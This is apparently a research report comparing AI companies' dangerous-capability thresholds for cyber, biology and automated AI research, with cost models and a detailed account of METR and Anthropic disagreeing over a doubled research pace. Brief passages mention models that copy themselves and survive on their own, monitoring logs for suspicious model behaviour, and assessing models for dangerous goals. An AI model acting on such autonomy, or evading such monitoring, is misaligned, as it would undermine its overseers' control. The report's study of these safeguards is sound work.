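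| **AI research** | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

OpenAI also has a High level for AI research. A model reaches it when it is as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

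### How one model could get different verdicts

In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber and added safeguards. The model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released the same month, has completed it in six of ten. But Anthropic had dropped its unfinished cyber category in February, so the model had no cyber threshold to cross.

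The companies also differ at the top of the scale. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cyber. Anterola and colleagues found no corresponding level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A model could therefore move from OpenAI's High level to Critical without crossing another cyber threshold at either of the other companies.

Even the cyber thresholds that roughly correspond use different criteria. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow. A model that automates attacks on well-defended companies meets OpenAI's description even if very few criminals would use it, but Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that the added harm was not severe.

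In biology, whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the comparison year. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. In May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time. As a hypothetical example, a novice's chance of making a weapon might be 1 per cent with the tools of 2021, 2 per cent with those of 2023 and 4 per cent with today's. A new model that raised the chance to 5 per cent would multiply it by 5, 2.5 or 1.25, depending on the baseline. If a company took "significant" to mean at least a doubling, the model would cross its threshold with either of the older baselines but not with the current one.

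An old baseline prevents small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If each new model were compared only with the tools before it, a series of 25 per cent increases might never trigger a threshold. But an old baseline can also attribute a danger to a model when that danger would exist without it. The Frontier Model Forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question.

The companies don't share a definition of catastrophe either. OpenAI's governance framework covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. An attack that killed 500 people would be well above OpenAI's threshold but would probably fall far short of Anthropic's definition.

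The companies' actual verdicts have also differed. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's biological threshold, although Anthropic and OpenAI had by then treated models of their own as having reached theirs, as a precaution. This is weak evidence about the thresholds, because each company used different tests on a different model, and the models' capabilities may have differed.

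### A cyber threshold in dollars

To compare thresholds written in different terms, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm. For cyberattacks, the harm that AI adds in a year is

added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. The subscript 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the values without it. The formula subtracts the harm that criminals would have done anyway, and Σ means that the results for all the routes of attack are added together.

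One of the ten routes is ransomware against large companies. Anterola and colleagues assume that, without AI, attackers make 50,000 attempts a year, and that half succeed and cause $4 million of harm each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts (10 per cent more), and that 60 per cent of these succeed, because Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack six times out of ten. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

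This figure depends heavily on the success rate. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed three of ten attempts, which would halve the added harm to $6 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, which they take from the ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. This method gives 8.4 per cent, which lowers the added harm to about $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

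The calculation also applies the 60 per cent success rate only to the extra attempts, which assumes that the model doesn't help the criminals behind the original 50,000. If their success rate also rose from 50 to 60 per cent, the formula would give 55,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, minus the original $100 billion, or $32 billion. The estimates for this one route run from $1.7 billion to $32 billion, and none of the assumptions behind them is absurd.

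The published total for all ten routes is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the damage at which a single incident counts as catastrophic under California's AI law. They acknowledge that a yearly total and a single incident are different things, and use the figure only as a rough reference. To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to restrict access until criminals got no more than 1.5 per cent of the help that public access would give them.

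That 1.5 per cent depends directly on the amount of cybercrime that would happen without AI. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion a year, from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. All the dollar figures scale with it:

| Cybercrime without AI, per year | Harm added by public access | Share of that exposure allowed under a $1 billion limit |
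|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

So the limit on access varies tenfold within the interval, even if the other inputs are accepted. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm is more robust. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. That is certainly too low as a worldwide total, but even that baseline would give about $2.3 billion of added harm.

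The estimate for restricted access is much less secure. Anterola and colleagues put the added harm at $0.32 billion a year if the company vets its customers, but this relies on guesses about how many attackers would get through. They assume that vetting reduces exposure to 0.1 per cent for low-skilled attackers and 9 per cent for state-level ones, and they cite no measurements for either number. If exposure were about three times what they assume, the harm would pass $1 billion a year.

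A more basic problem is that 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from less sophisticated crime, such as phishing and ransomware against small firms. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5. The dollar estimate gives no particular reason to draw the line where a model first completes the attack, because models on both sides of that line would add far more than $1 billion.

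Yet this is where Anterola and colleagues put their proposed minimum threshold. A model would cross it by completing the whole simulated attack at least sometimes, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). They justify the threshold separately from the dollar estimate, on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the attack. Completing it even sometimes is a real change in capability, and auditors could check for it.

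To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the exact method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. A model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time would cross the threshold in about 40 per cent of ten-run tests and in more than 99 per cent of hundred-run tests. In many borderline cases, the result would therefore depend on the number of runs, which they leave for the testers to fix in advance.

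They conclude that companies could agree on a common cyber threshold, but the numbers behind it are poorly calibrated. They call all their parameters illustrative and want expert estimates, incident data and audits of safeguards to replace them.

### Why biology yields no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but there is almost no data to put into it. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that N is close to zero in the historical record. Nobody has observed how often a modern novice gets from an idea to a working weapon, and h is a hypothetical death toll. Experts can estimate all three quantities, but there is no record of attacks that could correct their estimates.

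Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, releasing it and evading detection. If an attacker must complete every stage, help with one stage has a limited effect. For example, if a novice has a 50 per cent chance of planning the attack correctly and very small chances of completing the later stages, an AI that made the planning perfect would only double the novice's very small chance of success.

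However, some stages can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker could get a pathogen by either of two independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the overall chance would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. A calculation that included only one route would understate the risk. AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation may also be making the physical stages easier, so the difficulty of later stages could become less reassuring.

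Current tests mostly measure planning and laboratory knowledge. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers every stage, leaves room for stronger models to improve and has been checked by several organisations. They suggest a future threshold that would be reached when experts' estimates, combined by simulation, show that AI multiplies the chance of success by a factor fixed in advance, perhaps two. Most of the increase would have to come from the stages that are hardest now: obtaining materials, preparing the agent and releasing it. Nobody has these estimates, so Anterola and colleagues propose no number that a company could apply today.

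They consider the similar wording of the three lower thresholds a weak basis for a common threshold. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed its threshold for known weapons. Its threshold for novel weapons then referred to "significant help", which Anthropic admitted covered "many models already" if read literally. By July, Anthropic had replaced that wording with a test of whether a model can substitute for scarce specialists, of whom it thinks there might be hundreds. The new test is more specific, but an evaluator still has to decide when a model can substitute for one of them.

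### A limit on the rate of progress

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. A company would cross it if one of its models caused progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They gave up on using expected harm because there is no historical precedent for modeling how AI research could lead to it.

They argue that this limit fits all three companies' wording. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which adds one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months". Each month at that rate adds four extra months of progress, so the total is also one extra year if "several months" means three. Google DeepMind's "substantially" is vague enough to fit almost any number.

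But the thresholds match only in the total amount of extra progress. If AI tripled the rate of progress for a year, it would produce two extra years of progress, twice what either threshold requires, without reaching the proposed fivefold limit. Anterola and colleagues chose the least demanding of the three thresholds because they wanted a minimum that every company had already accepted. This common minimum permits some models that the strictest company's threshold would catch.

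They then tested Claude Mythos Preview against the limit. Their measure of progress is a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed the index, and Anthropic calculates its own version with different benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 when Anthropic released it in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, a gain of 16 points in 134 days. (Claude Opus 4.6 came between them, but less than three months before Mythos Preview, so the rule skips it.) For the trend, Anterola and colleagues used the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also 16 points but took 357 days:

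(16 ÷ 134) ÷ (16 ÷ 357) ≈ 2.66

Anthropic's models were therefore improving about 2.66 times as fast as before, well short of the limit of five. To reach that limit, Mythos Preview would have needed to gain about 30 points, for a score of 175. Including Opus 4.6 as the starting point raises the ratio only to 3.29. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a published chart, but an error of one point in each 16-point gain would still leave the ratio between about 2.4 and 3.

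The baseline matters more. It comes from just two models, and if the earlier pace had been about half as fast, the same gain would have reached the limit. The calculation also can't show whether automation caused the acceleration, since a company could get the same result by buying more computing power. And 2.66 is above Anthropic's own threshold of a factor of two, although that threshold has further conditions and people dispute whether Anthropic has crossed it.

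Anterola and colleagues consider only this one of the three proposals ready for use. It's easy to calculate from published scores, and small errors wouldn't change the conclusion about Mythos Preview. The factor of five has less support because it comes from OpenAI's wording, not from an estimate of how much acceleration society could handle.

### Convergence or copying

The companies agree more about what a safety policy should contain than about where to set its thresholds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine of the policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and some mechanism for accountability in all twelve. These counts show only whether a policy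 has a component, so two companies with bioweapon cut-offs of 20 and 90 per cent would both count as having a capability threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum makes a stronger case for convergence in biology. It compared the policies of its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that they use slightly different versions of the same threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum describes this as an emerging consensus among AI companies and biosafety experts.

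However, the Forum also acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so each developer has to decide how much help is too much. The companies also set their thresholds for people with different levels of skill. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background, which is close to what Microsoft calls a "medium-skilled actor". Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, while OpenAI's High level has no such condition. A model that helped a biology graduate succeed one time in twenty might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's.

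The companies did not arrive at their similar wording independently, which makes it weaker evidence for a real line. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and METR all published early versions of the idea in late 2023. OpenAI writes that its approach draws on METR's proposal and on industry best practice. Google DeepMind cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Forum as part of the discussion that informed its policy. The biosafety consensus came out of talks among the Forum's members and outside experts. Unlike the experts in the cyber-risk studies, who first gave their estimates privately, the companies could read one another's proposals from the start.

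A copied threshold can still be a good one. Far more people have a basic science education than could already make a biological weapon, so a model that helps the larger group make one could greatly increase the number of possible attackers. That is a sound reason to watch for models that help non-experts, whoever thought of it first, but it gets little stronger if five more companies adopt the same threshold.

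The differences between the companies are more informative, since copying can't explain them. OpenAI chose 2021 as its baseline for biology, while Anthropic chose 2023. For AI research, OpenAI chose a factor of five and Anthropic a factor of two. OpenAI has two cyber levels, Google DeepMind has one and Anthropic has none. Where the companies made their own choices, they drew their lines in different places, as a sceptic about the science would expect. Some of this variation probably reflects different attitudes to risk or commercial interests, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the published policies.

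Future agreement may be even harder to interpret, because lawmakers and companies now draw on each other's work. California's lawmakers drew on the companies' policies, but chose their own figures for the statute of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework, which exists partly to comply with that statute, has nearly the same figures. If other companies adopt them too, the most likely explanation will be that they are following the same law.

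## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research: evaluators judging the same evidence

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test different models against different thresholds, so their verdicts can't show whether evaluators with the same threshold and the same evidence would agree. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research provides a closer test, because both Anthropic and METR judged during 2026 whether the company had crossed it, and for part of that time they worked from the same private data.

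The threshold exists because of a possible feedback loop. If AI models do much of the work of building better models, and those models do it faster still, capabilities could grow more quickly than anyone can test or secure them. This could happen even if the models aren't dangerous in themselves when the loop begins.

### What counts as a doubled pace

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, the company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also meets the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. Nearly all the disagreement has been about this acceleration.

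Because progress compounds, doubling its pace squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a company normally trains with three times as much computing power each year and uses it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the company would make two years of progress in one, so the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

Researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, and the argument can be illustrated with Anthropic's numbers. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If it matters as much as their labour does, and its supply grows no faster than before, tripling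 the rate of discovery takes about 3², or nine, times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she then raises to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The policy requires the pace of progress to be double each of two baselines. The first is the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and the second is the pace it would now expect without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further if it continues. Anthropic doesn't have to observe the doubling if it expects it to happen.

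An evaluator applying this threshold can measure the past and present pace, but has to judge what the pace would be without AI, what caused the change, and what the future trend will be.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic had already given up one threshold for autonomous AI. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that calls for more testing, because it no longer thought the stronger safeguards were needed for such abilities at the level it had first considered. It said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

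The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. An earlier wording compared the acceleration with the pace of progress in 2018–2024, but version 3.4 has no reference years.

The February 2026 rewrite removed the entry-level threshold and kept the one for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month, the first under the new policy, acknowledges that the company's best model might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks. Removing the lower threshold just as models came near it looks bad, although the acceleration threshold stayed, and an entry-level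 researcher was always a rather loose proxy for the feedback loop. Version 3.4 says it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements, but it doesn't add any.

Anthropic reworded the acceleration test in April and again in July. The July change addressed a question raised in discussion about whether AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress would cross the threshold. Suppose good ideas become so hard to find that progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI restores the old rate. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress over time looks normal. Anthropic decided that this doesn't cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue at the same rate if the slowdown kept cancelling out the help from AI.

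That answer is sensible, but it settled a basic point about what the threshold means only four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Ruling out Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating the company's research. Much of the evidence in the February report comes from the model's system card, the technical document released with the model.

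Automated tests could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, it had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence only for models below 0.6. That cut-off rested on the judgement of the person who designed the tests, and a score above it didn't show that the model was equivalent.

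The company also asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. None thought so. They said it couldn't manage an ambiguous, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

The same people, all staff at one company, estimated how much the model raised productivity. Their answers ran from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100. Cotra's reasoning can be used to convert these answers roughly into a pace of progress. If algorithms and computing power each contribute half of normal progress, and labour and experiments matter equally, then multiplying researchers' productivity by L multiplies the overall pace by (1 + √L) / 2. The median answer (L = 2) implies a pace about 1.2 times normal, the lowest 1.07 times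 and the highest 1.9 times.

Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement directly. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. It concluded that no model met the threshold and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

In May, METR published a review of this part of the report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. It considered the survey weak because of its small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the lack of finer answer options. A yes-or-no question can record the same answer from someone who sees a 45 per cent chance and someone who sees a 1 per cent chance. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all answer "no", up to about 17 per cent of all staff could still disagree, at 95 per cent confidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no",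 which barely changes the statistics but weakens confidence in the survey.

METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. AI could speed up research a great deal before it automates all of it, which is why the policy has a separate acceleration test. METR kept its verdict in an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

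Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. Kappa compares only verdicts, so this case would count as perfect agreement, although METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

### Measuring the pace with a capability index

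By the summer, the question was mostly about pace. Anthropic's main public measure of it is AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's method, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the steepness is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 20 points above should score 88 per cent. Analysts can use the index to compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results connect the tests. The index also keeps rising after models reach the top of older benchmarks, because harder benchmarks still separate them.

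An analyst calculates the acceleration by plotting capability against time, fitting one line to the baseline period and another to the recent period, and dividing the recent slope by the baseline slope. The units cancel out, but the calculation still assumes that a 10-point gain represents as much progress at 150 as at 120, which isn't guaranteed. Most benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, so the index may not show progress, or a lack of it, on messier work.

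The index is also slow to show a change. When a new model raises the slope, the research behind that model is already months old, and evaluators need results from several models to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good result.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the newly revised threshold. The public version assesses the company's models as of 15 July and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), puts the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

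The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR read this version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

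METR published its conclusions in two documents on 5 November. The first was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

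The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a longer period. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

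| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |
| Capability index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't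 the explanation.

These results make Anthropic's February estimate look wrong in hindsight. The company had seen steady progress, but by METR's dating the faster pace had begun about four months earlier. Anthropic's models had previously been gaining around 16 points a year on the index, so four months would add about 5 points at that pace and about 11 at double it. The mistake is understandable because a single model that did unusually well or badly could hide a difference that small.

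On 6 November, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been passed already. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. She based her view on METR's finding that the pace was about twice the earlier one, and on its view that AI was probably the main reason the pace was continuing.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, and that it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations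 of current models.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model didn't seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. Zinner points out that this and the seemingly opposite statement in the prospectus can both be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is going.

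### Why the verdicts differed

Several of these verdicts only seem to conflict, because they concern different things:

| Who judged | What they judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August report | Its models on 15 July | Not crossed |
| Most researchers involved at METR and Anthropic | The same models | Leaning towards not crossed |
| Cotra | Progress up to October | Crossed |
| Anthropic, system card | Claude Mythos 5.2 alone | Not crossed, but uncertain |
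| Anthropic, prospectus | Expected models and the overall pace | Crossed |

Most of the people who judged the same models from the private data leaned the same way. Cotra's verdict covers three more months of progress, so if the pace was still rising, she and they could all be right. This is better agreement than the November exchange might suggest. But "most" isn't a count, so it can't be used to calculate kappa. METR's researchers also weren't fully independent, because they used Anthropic's data and index and had spent weeks talking to its staff.

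Much of the remaining disagreement is to be expected so close to the threshold. METR's range for the acceleration runs from about 1.3 to 3. Since these are ratios, the natural midpoint is the square root of 1.3 × 3, which is 1.97. (METR got the same number from the private August report, but this is a coincidence.) If the range is treated as a 90 per cent interval, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 48 per cent.

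If two careful judges make independent estimates with errors of that size, and the true acceleration is 1.97, they will reach the same verdict only about half the time, which is no better than chance. If the true acceleration is 3, they will agree about 90 per cent of the time using the same methods. A split verdict at 1.97 is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is badly defined or that the judges are incompetent. It mostly shows that the true acceleration is close to 2. A year at 1.97 times the normal pace produces only 11 fewer days' worth of normal progress than a year at exactly double, a difference few people would consider important.

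The width of the range is a more serious problem than the closeness to the threshold of 2. METR's estimates from the index run from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9, far above the threshold, depending only on the method of analysis. With that much uncertainty, evaluators could often reach the wrong verdict even if the true acceleration were 1.5 or 2.5.

#### Definitions

Evaluators who agree on the numbers can also reach opposite verdicts because of the policy's wording. Suppose that progress is running at exactly twice its earlier rate, and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, as METR guesses. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the earlier rate, and the current pace is only about 1.67 times that (2 ÷ 1.2). Version 3.4 requires the pace to be double both the earlier rate and the rate expected without AI, so on a strict reading the company wouldn't have crossed the threshold.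 If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80 per cent, the pace would have to reach about 2.67 times the earlier rate to do so.

A looser reading of the threshold is also defensible. If the pace had to be double what it would be without AI, AI would already have to account for the whole doubling, and there would be little point in asking separately whether it plausibly accounts for a substantial part. The separate question suggests that Anthropic meant to allow for some help from other causes. On that reading, the same numbers put the company right at the threshold.

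The choice of baseline matters in a similar way. Anthropic believed that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025. If so, and if that faster period lasted for three generations of models, it could itself count as the fastest progress without significant help from AI, which would raise the baseline and lower the ratio. Anthropic could settle both questions by rewriting a few sentences, which more data on current models won't do.

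#### Redacted evidence

METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a description of how to double the pace of AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But because of the redactions, outsiders can check little besides the index.

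The August report shows how much difference this can make. Someone who read "less than a factor of 2" would probably have thought a crossing unlikely, while someone who read the private version would have put the chance not far below half. They would disagree because they had different evidence, and might well agree if each read the other's document.

Access to the redacted evidence didn't remove the uncertainty. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret it. This shared uncertainty supports the sceptics more than a disagreement between insiders and outsiders does, because the people who were unsure had seen the most evidence.

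#### Forecasts

Anthropic based its 10 November verdict on expectations about future models, which are harder to check than measurements. Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't identify those models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it couldn't discuss.

There is still a good reason to let a forecast count, because waiting for lagging indicators, which Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus supply much of its evidence, would use up the lead time a threshold is meant to provide. But a forecast also gives the company more freedom to decide when it has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had recorded its forecasts with an outside body before making the decision, anyone could later compare them with the results.

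A prospectus is also an unusual place for a safety verdict. A company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, which encourages it to disclose a threshold crossing early. Investors may also like to hear that the company's research is speeding up. Neither incentive makes the verdict wrong, but both differ from the incentives behind a risk report.

### Low risk on either side of the line

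In May, Anthropic and METR disagreed about the evidence, and in November they disagreed about how to describe the acceleration, but both times they agreed that the risk was low. Whether the July models had crossed the threshold made little difference to anyone's estimate of how dangerous they were.

METR calls the line an "early warning threshold". A doubled pace makes it more likely that dangerous models will arrive sooner than expected, but it doesn't make July's models dangerous. Cotra considers the acceleration the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years because of where it might lead.

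If the threshold is an informative early warning, risk should rise noticeably in the period after a company crosses it, but too little time has passed to find out. The only change in Anthropic's risk ratings known to have come in August had another cause. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

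The researchers leaned against concluding that the threshold had been crossed, but that also didn't settle whether to act. If there was a 48 per cent chance that the pace had doubled, and a doubling does signal danger, precautions are worthwhile for anyone who thinks missing the danger would be at least 10 per cent worse than a false alarm. Most people who worry about this feedback loop think it would be far more than 10 per cent worse.

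The measures that Anthropic plans at the threshold are mostly about security and oversight. It intends to:

- undertake ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models systematically for dangerous goals;
- make its own testers better at breaking the safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programmes together;
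- publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one outside body.

The policy's stricter recommendations for the whole industry include controls that would constrain even a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself promises to delay development or release in some cases. One is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Another is when every competitor that has, or is about to have, such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic then has to match their standard.

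A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold. But acceleration describes a company's whole research effort, and on 10 November Anthropic explicitly declined to base its verdict on current models. It is therefore unclear whether the announcement means that any particular model counts as "highly capable", and so whether it brought the promised delays closer. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications.

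On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company did this to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that proposes five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that the threshold is meant to detect. The pause and the threshold therefore address related worries, but Amodei presents the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards his proposed laws, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause releases when it meets the threshold.

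A pause in general releases would also be poorly suited to this danger, because the feedback loop would run inside the company, on models that its researchers can use whether or not the public can.

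## Forecasts of when AI would match expert virologists

Anthropic's verdict of 10 November relied on expectations about future models that nobody outside the company can check yet. In biology, some forecasts about thresholds can already be checked. They are a useful test because people who understand a capability well enough to set a threshold for it should know roughly what current models lack and how hard it would be to supply, and so should have some idea when AI will reach the threshold.

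### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 10 per cent to an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better to answer 50 per cent every time.

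Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 per cent chance should happen. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If models cross a fifth of the thresholds that people ask about in a given year, someone who answers 20 per cent to every question will be perfectly calibrated without knowing which thresholds will be crossed. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

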